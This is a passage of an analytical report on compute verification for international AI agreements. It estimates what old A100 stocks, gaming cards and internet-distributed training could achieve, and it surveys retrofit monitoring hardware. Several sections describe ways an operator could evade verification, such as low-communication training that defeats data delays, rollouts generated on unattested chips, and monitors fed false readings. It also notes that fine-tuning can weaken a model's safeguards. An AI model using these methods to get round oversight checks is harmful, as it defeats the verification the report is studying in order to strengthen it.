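The table repeats the calculation for smaller parts of the stock. The power column assumes 1 kilowatt per chip including cooling, as in the earlier estimate of running costs.

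| Part of the stock | A100s | FLOP in 100 days | Relative to Grok 4 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 220% | 1,000 MW |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 22% | 100 MW |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2% | 10 MW |

A cautious verifier who plans for 2 million to 3 million Ampere chips would double or triple every row.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Developers have probably finished larger ones without publishing the totals, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models' training compute after early 2025. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November, enough for a run of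 that size in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. All million A100s together could do about a fifth as much computation in the same time.

The stock of old chips looks larger when compared with what a country with few new chips can build. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the rated capacity of a million A100s.

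The old chips' computing power also looks larger when compared with the models people use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the stages after pre-training. So 100,000 A100s could do the computation for a leading model in about three months.

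McCandlish's figure applies only to "most" models, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. The figure also leaves out the many experiments developers run before training a model and, if a small model was trained on a larger one's output, the training of the larger model. Someone with only old chips would have to run those experiments or copy published methods, but could train on the output of an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

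DeepSeek trained V3 in 2,788,000 H800 hours. Even if each H800 did the work of 6.3 A100s, its full advantage at 8-bit precision, 10,000 A100s could repeat the run in about 74 days at the same utilization. Renting those A100s for 100 days at the December 2025 price would cost about $32 million. For comparison, Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in early 2025, as a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by the writer Ethan Mollick that Willison quotes. A 100-day run on 10,000 A100s would just pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require large developers to test their models.

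### Why a million A100s would achieve less

Probably no single owner has a million A100s. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they hold the same share of A100s, gathering the full million would require chips from all five and from many smaller owners. A single owner might be able to supply ten thousand, since the two Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied together had 24,000 A100s.

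Larger clusters also have more failures. At the rates in those two clusters, a million A100s in 125,000 eight-GPU servers would have about 290 to 810 server failures a day, or one every two to five minutes. An ordinary training run, in which one fault can stop every chip, would spend most of its time restarting. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have three to eight failures a day, which operators already handle.

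Utilization of 40% is therefore optimistic for the largest pool. At 11%, the figure Mirae Asset gave for SpaceXAI, a million A100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, less than Grok 4's training compute.

Memory limits how the chips can divide the work. Under a common training method, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes about 16 bytes, because the chips store the number, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes before it processes any data. That would fill 200 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s, or 25 servers. Nvidia's B300 has 270 gigabytes, so about 60 would be enough, and they fit in a single rack where NVLink connects all 72 GPUs. In a standard A100 server, NVLink connects only eight. Traffic between servers uses a slower network, which can leave chips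 idle while they wait for data.

The A100 also lacks an 8-bit floating-point format. It can multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed, which is why it counts as about a third of an H100, but training usually needs the far wider range of sizes that floating-point numbers cover. One H100 training at 8-bit precision can therefore replace about six A100s, rather than the three that its H100-equivalent rating implies. The totals in the table are not inflated by this, since they use the 16-bit speed.

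A million A100s would draw about a gigawatt, close to the capacity of the largest AI data centers, and would be hard to hide on one site. But 10,000 of them would draw about ten megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center.

### Gains in speed, memory and energy use since the A100

An A100 is less outdated than the general trend in GPUs suggests. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released through 2025 and fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each measure. The table converts their rates for the best chip of each year into gains over two years, roughly the gap between generations, and over the five years from the A100 to the B300. The last column compares those two chips directly, using the 80-gigabyte A100.

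| Measure | Yearly growth | Two-year trend | Five-year trend | A100 to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 68.7% | 2.8× | 13.7× | 7.2× |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 1.7× | 3.7× | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 1.7× | 3.7× | about 4× |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.8× |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | 2.4× | 9.1× | 2.6× |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, has grown about as much as the trend predicts, and so has memory size. Computing speed has grown only about half as much as the trend predicts, and speed per watt less than a third as much. One reason is that the long-run trend includes a jump from before the A100. Support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, followed in 2017 by Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, and the A100 already has both.

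Newer chips gain more from shorter number formats. A B300 at 8-bit precision is about 14 times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit, and at 4-bit precision it is about 45 times as fast. Four-bit arithmetic is useful mainly for running trained models. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gains can continue, since the formats cannot keep getting shorter.

At 16-bit precision, about 140,000 B300s would replace a million A100s. Prices have also risen, so speed per dollar has improved less than speed. Across all the GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, 16-bit speed per dollar grew about 41% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Neither rate matters much to someone who already owns the old chips and cannot buy new ones.

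### Pooling clusters with little communication

In ordinary training, chips that work on different parts of the data combine their results after every step, which may take only seconds. Clusters in different cities need extremely fast links to keep up. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces this traffic. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023, and later methods of the same family vary its details. It works in rounds:

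1. Every cluster starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each cluster trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps. The chips inside a cluster communicate as usual, but clusters do not contact one another.
3. Each cluster calculates how far its model's parameters have moved from their starting values, and sends out the differences.
4. A coordinator averages the differences from all the clusters. It then updates the shared model, adding some of the movement from earlier rounds to keep the direction steady.
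5. The clusters download the updated model and start the next round.

In DeepMind's original experiment, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later versions send one part of the model at a time while training continues, and use fewer bits for the differences.

A model with 100 billion parameters occupies 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. If each training step lasts 10 seconds and clusters exchange a full set of corrections after every step, each cluster needs a link of at least 160 gigabits per second. If they exchange corrections every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes), each needs an average of only 0.32 gigabits per second, which is slower than many businesses' internet connections.

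With a method like this, ten owners with 10,000 A100s each could train one model together without building a new data center. A failed server would interrupt only its own cluster. Each cluster would still have to hold the entire model, which takes at least 20 of the larger A100s for 100 billion parameters. The method can therefore pool small clusters but not single chips scattered among many owners.

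DiLoCo can also make it easier to combine different chip generations. At 16-bit precision, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100. In a conventional run combining both, the H100s would wait for the A100s at every step unless the operator gave the H100s more work. With DiLoCo, a cluster of H100s could complete 500 steps while an equally large cluster of A100s completed about 156, and the coordinator could give the slower cluster's result less weight. This would reduce the waiting that made Colossus 1 inefficient, but the coordinator would be averaging models that have had unequal amounts of training.

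The copies of the model drift apart during each round, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. This loss tends to grow with the number of clusters, so a plan to pool 100 clusters is much more speculative than a plan to pool ten. DeepMind's original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, which makes them weak evidence for a model a thousand times larger, although other groups have since trained models with billions of parameters this way.

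Low-communication training also weakens the defense Petrie and Aarne propose, which is to delay incoming data by a few seconds. Such a delay would barely slow a cluster that exchanges results once every 83 minutes. To be effective, the delay would have to be about as long as the interval between exchanges, and the operator could respond by lengthening that interval.

### The same chips, fewer calculations per model

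A fixed stock of chips falls further behind the largest training run every year, but better algorithms let it train more capable models. The rate at which it falls behind is fairly well established. Epoch AI attributes the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute to more chips, longer runs and better hardware. The 69% yearly growth in the 16-bit speed of individual chips accounts for about a third of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from developers buying more chips and using them for longer.

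Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Evidence from 2026 is less systematic. The commenter on backslashN's post guesses that methods introduced that year gave about three times as much effective compute. If so, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would now take about 10²⁶.

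The figure for running models is larger than the one for training them. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and longer training of small models both contribute to that decline, so it is weak evidence of how much compute training requires.

Suppose the largest run in December 2026 used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the trend implies, and 10,000 A100s train for 100 days. After t more years:

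share of the largest run = 1.1 × 10²⁵ / (5 × 10²⁷ × 5^t)

equivalent compute using 2026 methods = 1.1 × 10²⁵ × 2^(12t/8)

| Years after December 2026 | Share of the largest run | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | |
| 1 | 0.04% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 0.009% | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 0.002% | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

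By this estimate, 10,000 A100s could produce the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model after a little over two years, with a full range of 16 months to almost four years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that level. If 3.3% of the chips failed each year, about nine in ten would still work after three years, so failures barely change the result.

The calculation assumes that the owner can use the new methods and that the methods work at this scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements are weak or harmful in small runs and become more valuable as compute grows. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An owner of 10,000 A100s would be at the upper end of that range and get the full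 benefit. But an improvement that only helps at 10²⁷ FLOP would be of no use to them, so estimates based on the largest runs may overstate what a small stock of chips gains.

Access to methods depends partly on policy. Under Plan A, a proposed international framework, developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that McCandlish's figure undermines this reasoning, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be sufficient. The commenter fairly objects that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If those capabilities first appear in models that take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, it would take about four years of progress at the central rate before 10,000 A100s could reach them in 100 days. If they first appear at 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 A100s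 could already reach them in that time.

A fixed cap on FLOP therefore becomes less protective as algorithms improve. One alternative is to limit a measure of the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). Such a limit would apply equally to models trained on A100s and on Rubin chips. However, it would not capture abilities gained through later reinforcement learning, and an inspector cannot measure the loss of an undeclared model.

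### Running models and reinforcement learning on old chips

Inference is much easier than training to split among scattered chips. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and handles separate requests, so the groups don't need to communicate. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model with 397 billion parameters at one byte each. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it can store parameters in a compact format and convert them before use. At one copy per server, 10,000 A100s could run 1,250 copies. If each copy served 20 AI agents at once (a round number for illustration), the chips would support 25,000 agents.

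New chips are improving faster at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It finds that agent capacity, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

These two growth rates allow a rough comparison between new and existing chips. For every unit of computing power at the start of the year, the industry added 1.6 units of computing power and 3.6 units of agent capacity. Each new unit of computing power therefore came with about 2.25 times as much agent capacity as an average existing unit. (This assumes that the existing chips kept the same rating.)

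The old stock's share of inference capacity therefore falls faster than its share of computing power. If no old chips were retired and no more were sold, a share of 100% would fall to 1% in about three years if agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, or in 4.8 years at 2.6-fold growth. One year of data is a weak basis for a three-year projection, however. The projection also supports the sunset argument only for claims about shares, because the old chips can still run as many agents as before.

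Direct tests show even larger gains, although they do not isolate the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that a B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 on long coding tasks. The B300 used a 4-bit format and the H100 an 8-bit one, so the result reflects both the better chip and the shorter numbers. Nvidia says that its GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That figure comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. It notes that Nvidia supplied a tuned setup for the GB300, while the testers configured the H200 themselves. The gap in hardware alone is probably smaller. Neither test includes the A100, which is slower than the H100 and H200 and lacks their 8-bit format.

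The capability of the models that fit on the old servers matters most to someone running agents in secret, and it improves over time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier. Some downloadable models already have hazardous skills. Bogaart and colleagues report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. At December 2025 prices, $1,000 would rent an eight-GPU A100 server for almost four days. An owner of old chips who downloads such a model doesn't need to train one.

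When old chips generate the attempts for reinforcement learning and a faster cluster elsewhere updates the model, the link between them can have modest bandwidth. The cluster periodically sends out new parameters, and the old chips send back text. For the 100-billion-parameter model, one full update an hour requires about 0.44 gigabits per second to each site. The returning text requires much less, since even a million tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, takes only about 0.03 gigabits per second.

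Practice attempts generated on separate chips will come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which makes learning less efficient if the delay is too long. Tasks that take an agent hours increase this delay but also leave more time to transfer data. A developer could therefore update a model on attested chips and generate most of its practice attempts on A100s elsewhere, and the attested chips' reports would omit the work done on the A100s.

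## Consumer GPUs

Gaming cards, the GPUs that people buy for home computers, can also train and run AI models. None of them can attest, and makers still ship more than ten million graphics boards a quarter, so the first premise of the sunset argument fails for them. All gaming cards together may have about a third as much 8-bit computing power as all the world's AI accelerators. Most of that power is scattered among private owners, so it is very hard to gather for a frontier training run, but a single card is enough to run or modify a downloaded model.

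### How many gaming cards exist

Since Epoch AI's chip counts leave out gaming cards, the best source is quarterly data on graphics boards for PCs from Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm. Makers shipped 12.7 million boards in the third quarter of 2021, when Nvidia had 78% of the market, according to TechPowerUp. TechPowerUp also reports that they shipped 9.5 million in the second quarter of 2024, when Nvidia had 88%. The growth rates in that report imply shipments of about 6.3 million in the second quarter of 2023. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives the latest figure, 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026.

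Nvidia's RTX 30, 40 and 50 series, launched in 2020, 2022 and 2025, are the gaming cards best suited to AI. Makers shipped about 230 million graphics cards between late 2020 and mid-2026, at an average of 10 million a quarter. If Nvidia made 85% of them and three quarters of those were from these RTX series, it shipped about 150 million RTX cards. The three-quarters share is a guess, because the published summaries do not break sales down by model. A reasonable range for the RTX total is 100 million to 190 million.

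The number still in use is even less certain. The shipment figures do not subtract discarded cards, and they leave out laptops, many of which contain RTX chips. Jon Peddie Research's forecasts of the installed base have also changed a great deal. The firm predicted 119 million boards in use by 2028 (GFreeman, *Q3'24 PC Graphics AiB Shipments Decreased 14.5% Compared to the Last Quarter*). A year later, it predicted 152 million by 2029 (Jon Peddie Research, 2025), and its latest forecast is 193 million by 2030.

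Gaming cards also vary widely in speed. On the 8-bit measure used for H100-equivalents, the popular RTX 3060 counts as about 5% of an H100 and the RTX 5090, the fastest of the RTX 50 series, as about 42%. If the average is 10%, 150 million cards amount to 15 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 6 million to 28 million. That is close to Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of more than 15 million for all AI accelerators, but only a third of the 45 million estimated for September. Gaming cards' share of total computing power is also shrinking as new AI chips are added, since quarterly shipments of graphics boards are about the same as in 2021.

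### The RTX 5090 compared with data center chips

The table uses Nvidia's specifications, without the higher speeds it advertises for calculations that skip zeros. Link speeds count both directions.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training speed (FLOP/s) | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak 8-bit speed (operations per second) | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
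| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | 1,800 GB/s (NVLink) |
| Rated power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Approximate price | $2,000 at launch | $25,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 |

At 16-bit precision, it takes nearly five RTX 5090s to match one H100. Gaming cards look like a bargain because those five would cost less than $10,000 at the launch price. Prices have risen since, which Mujtaba attributes to a memory shortage in *NVIDIA Secured 94% GPU Market Share In Q4 25*. For training, the RTX 5090 is only about two thirds as fast as an A100, partly because Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they add up 16-bit products at 32-bit precision, as training normally requires.

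Small memory and slow links limit large-scale training on consumer GPUs more than computing speed does. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes the memory of 50 RTX 5090s, 20 H100s or nine B200s. The B200s can sit in one rack and exchange data over NVLink. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, and Nvidia lets network adapters read GPU memory directly only on its professional and data center products. Data from a gaming card therefore has to pass through the host computer's memory to reach another machine.

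Links between homes are slower still. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin considers a 7.5-billion-parameter model split by layers across many machines. For a single 4,000-token passage, each machine must send the next 67 megabytes of intermediate results, which takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 5.6 milliseconds on a data center network. At the slower speed, sending that passage through all 32 layers would take almost three minutes if each layer were on a separate machine.

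### License terms and attestation

Nvidia's license for its GeForce gaming drivers prohibits their use in data centers, with an exception for blockchain processing. The restriction applies only to the software, but a card is of little use for AI without Nvidia's driver. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its other chips therefore has a strong reason not to fill a data center with RTX 5090s. The license would hardly deter a government or a developer already hiding a training run.

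Nvidia does not offer confidential computing on any GeForce card. An inspector therefore has to treat an RTX 5090 like an A100.

Workstation cards are less uniform. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 GB of memory and about 2.4 times the 16-bit training speed. It costs several times as much and also lacks NVLink. Nvidia lists confidential computing as a feature of the server edition but not the workstation edition. The shared design suggests that Nvidia could have enabled attestation on the RTX 5090 and chose not to, although gaming cards may lack the individual keys and certificates that attestation requires. Older workstation cards, such as the RTX 6000 Ada, belong with the gaming cards.

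### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on gaming cards

To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a cluster must sustain about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the number of RTX 5090s required is:

1.16 × 10¹⁹ / (2.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 138,000

The gaming cards would cost about $280 million at the launch price, excluding the host computers. They would draw about 110 megawatts, assuming 0.8 kilowatts per card including its share of the host computer and cooling. The cluster would therefore need a power supply fit for a large data center, or about ten sites of 11 megawatts each. About 29,000 H100s could do the same work on roughly 40 megawatts.

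The purchase itself could be harder to notice. The 138,000 cards equal only 1.1% of the graphics boards shipped in one quarter, but few of those boards are RTX 5090s. If 2% are (an assumption, since Nvidia does not publish the number), buying the cards in one quarter would take more than half the world's supply of RTX 5090s. Buying them over two years would take about 7%. The buyer could also use many resellers or add second-hand RTX 4090s.

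Shipment data would show a surge in demand but not who was buying. When sales of high-end boards jumped in spring 2026 despite rising prices, Peddie could only theorize that consumers were buying before prices rose further. During the cryptocurrency boom that ended in 2022, miners filled warehouses with gaming cards and caused an obvious shortage, but it was often unclear who the individual buyers were.

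Matching the largest training run would be far harder. If that run now takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the trend implies, a rival would need about 6.9 million RTX 5090s and 5.5 gigawatts of power. Under the same 2% assumption, that many GPUs would be nearly seven years of world supply.

### Training over the internet

Someone who cannot buy enough cards might borrow them from volunteers. The low-communication methods described earlier require each site to hold a full copy of the model, so a single gaming card can serve as a site only if the model is small. Pluralis, a company working on training models over the internet, instead gives each card only a few layers and compresses the data passing between cards about 100-fold.

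The table lists the main training runs conducted over the internet up to late 2026. Where no compute total is available, the figure is an estimate from the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) covers the model of that name and its predecessors, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) covers Pluralis-8B. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* covers the company's other runs, and *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes the model of that name.

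| Model | Date | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 20 participants, each with at least 8 B200s |
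| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, 55% with RTX 4090s or 5090s |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five data centers |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home GPUs and rented machines |

Covenant-72B used the most compute. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* gives about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70. The larger number probably counts everyone who took part at any time. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. But an eight-B200 server rents for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz, so this was a run on data center hardware in different places.

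Orion-100B is larger, but its developers stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run was a test of the system, which reached about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers plan to add gaming cards later.

#### What Pluralis-8B shows about home computers

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on gaming cards. It ran for 40 days and produced 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Based on Avraham and colleagues' figures, the pool's combined 16-bit speed equaled that of about 41 H100s, and the run used about 22% of it. At that utilization, the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example would need about 250,000 RTX 5090s instead of 138,000.

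The contributors' machines had more memory than typical gaming PCs. Pluralis required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of RAM and a 200-megabit connection. Half the machines had at least 504 GB of RAM, which suggests that many were servers, perhaps rented. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own and ran the model's first and last layers only on those.

Pluralis also recruited on a small scale, admitting about 60 contributors at a time. Over the whole run, 612 different internet addresses tried to join. More people might have tried if there had been more room, but a run on 138,000 volunteered cards would need to recruit far more people. Such a run would also be public. Pluralis ran a dashboard and an admission server that kept records of contributors and could expel them by refusing to renew their credentials. A government could demand those records or order the operator to shut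 the server down.

#### The gap to frontier runs

In December 2025, training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The compute used for internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

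The runs of 2026 fell well short of that trend. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience. That is still about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but only about a ten-thousandth of the compute the trend implies for the largest run in December 2026. The gap seems to have widened during the year. Pluralis-8B, the largest of the runs that relied mainly on consumer and workstation cards, used about 1/16,000 as much compute as Grok 4.

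A much larger run could change this. BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a model with a trillion parameters. The model the network has since released, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has a hundredth as many.

Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically possible, but doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. The largest volunteer computing project has been Folding@home, which simulated proteins on home computers and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a leading 2023 model. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so paying participants might gather far more compute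 than relying on volunteers.

Scattering the work also wastes computation. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, dividing a run among eight sites had the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, which would raise the number of cards in the example from 138,000 to more than 800,000.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

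In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect intelligence agencies and data center inspectors to notice quickly if a state or large company used these cards at scale. Use would be more obvious the more of the supply one buyer took, and they doubt that enough cards exist for anyone to build a significant stockpile. They add that large companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards offer more computing power for the money.

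This is convincing for frontier training, which would take millions of the best cards and several gigawatts, but less convincing for an agreement with a fixed cap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and a state could plausibly buy 138,000 cards over two years. Whether it could hide them would depend more on the 110 megawatts of electricity than on the purchases. Companies avoid gaming cards, but this is weak evidence that evaders would too, since companies can buy better chips and have to respect the license.

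Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If inspectors checked one card in a thousand, they would expect to check about 138 of the cards in the example. But a buyer of 100 cards would have a 90% chance of avoiding every check. The method also fails if the buyer uses people with convincing paperwork as fronts.

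#### Running and modifying models on one card

Small-scale misuse is a more serious problem for the exemption. Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious actors could use consumer cards to run AI models and to fine-tune them (train them further). They consider the danger limited because secure hardware would prevent these actors from obtaining the weights of powerful models.

That reply does not cover models whose developers publish the weights. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that lag holds, one gaming card in late 2027 will be able to run a model that does about as well on those measures as the best models of late 2026. The measures include exam questions and users' votes, so small models may be further behind on long, difficult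 tasks. Even so, a dangerous ability could spread to home computers long before governments replace or register the old data center chips.

A single RTX 5090 can run and fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take 15 GB and fit easily in the card's memory. The card can read 15 GB about 120 times a second, so it could generate up to about 120 tokens a second for one user. To fine-tune the model, the owner can train a small set of additional parameters and leave the originals unchanged. Training on 10 million tokens this way would take at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six hours at 40% utilization. People can use such methods to train a model for a particular job or to weaken its safeguards.

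No feasible limit on stockpiling would prevent this, because the owner needs only one card. Controlling the release of weights would do more, but it cannot retrieve models people have already downloaded.

#### Cards already sold

If small amounts of computing power proved dangerous, governments might want attestation on new gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would help much, because recalling the existing cards would be impractical. More than 100 million have been sold, mostly to unregistered buyers, so a recall would depend on voluntary returns. They conclude that governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, and that restrictions on new cards would probably not be worth the burden on trade and ordinary users.

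Waiting for old cards to wear out is a poor alternative, because a gaming card that runs a few hours a day may last many years, and better small models make it more useful in the meantime. Restrictions on new cards might still make large clusters harder to build. Aarne and Petrie mention a small tax on cards that have fast networking or can run any software, which would favor products such as game consoles that run only approved programs. The tax would gradually reduce the supply of cards suitable for a secret cluster without affecting what owners of existing cards can do at home.

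## Verifying old chips without built-in attestation

If chips cannot attest, inspectors could still verify some of their work by adding monitoring hardware to the servers, by recording a data center's network traffic and recomputing samples of the work, or by setting the chips timed tests. An A100's declared work could then count towards V, the work that inspectors have verified. These methods are still designs or prototypes, and all need the operator's cooperation. Finding undeclared chips takes sales records, inspections and intelligence work.

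### Hardware added to old servers

A retrofit adds verification equipment to an existing server. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate monitoring processor, simple enough for outsiders to audit, and consider several places to put it.

A spare PCIe slot is the easiest place to attach a monitoring device. Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read a GPU's memory directly, so a card in that slot could take snapshots of a model during training for an auditor to check later. But the data passes through other parts of the server on its way to the card, and a sophisticated operator might rig one of them to supply false readings.

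The monitor could also replace the server's management controller, a small computer that staff use to supervise the machine. This controller already receives data such as power use, and replacing it would not slow the accelerators. In Nvidia's newest racks the controller is a plug-in module, but in older servers it is typically on the motherboard and harder to replace. A monitor in this position would also be outside the main flow of data, so an operator could again feed it false readings.

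Petrie and Aarne see more promise in replacing the network card, which carries data between a server and the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia racks, so other makers can evidently supply compatible ones. The main obstacle is cost, because large cloud companies have built their own networking and encryption systems around the cards they use now.

#### Why a monitor on the data path need not trust the accelerator

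An accelerator needs data and instructions from outside, and in a large training run it must also send results to other chips. If all of this traffic passes through a monitor, the monitor can record every input and output, whatever happens inside the chip. It can then redo a small random part of the declared calculation and compare the results. An A100 has 108 nearly identical processing units, so a monitor that could redo the work of one unit would need just under 1% of the chip's speed.

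Altered firmware could make the accelerator report a false serial number or operation count, so Petrie and Aarne's monitor uses neither and treats the accelerator as a black box. This also makes the monitor easier to adapt to chips from different makers. The monitor can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which stops undeclared chips from joining the run directly. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over PCIe would take about 0.5% as much computation as the chip can do.

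A monitor in the network card misses data that stays inside the server. The eight GPUs in an A100 server exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. This gap matters little for a run on 10,000 A100s, which has to pass results among 1,250 servers. But an operator could fine-tune or run a model inside a single server and send out only text. Baker and colleagues point out that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changing proprietary parts, some of which come packaged with the chips.

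#### Sealing the server

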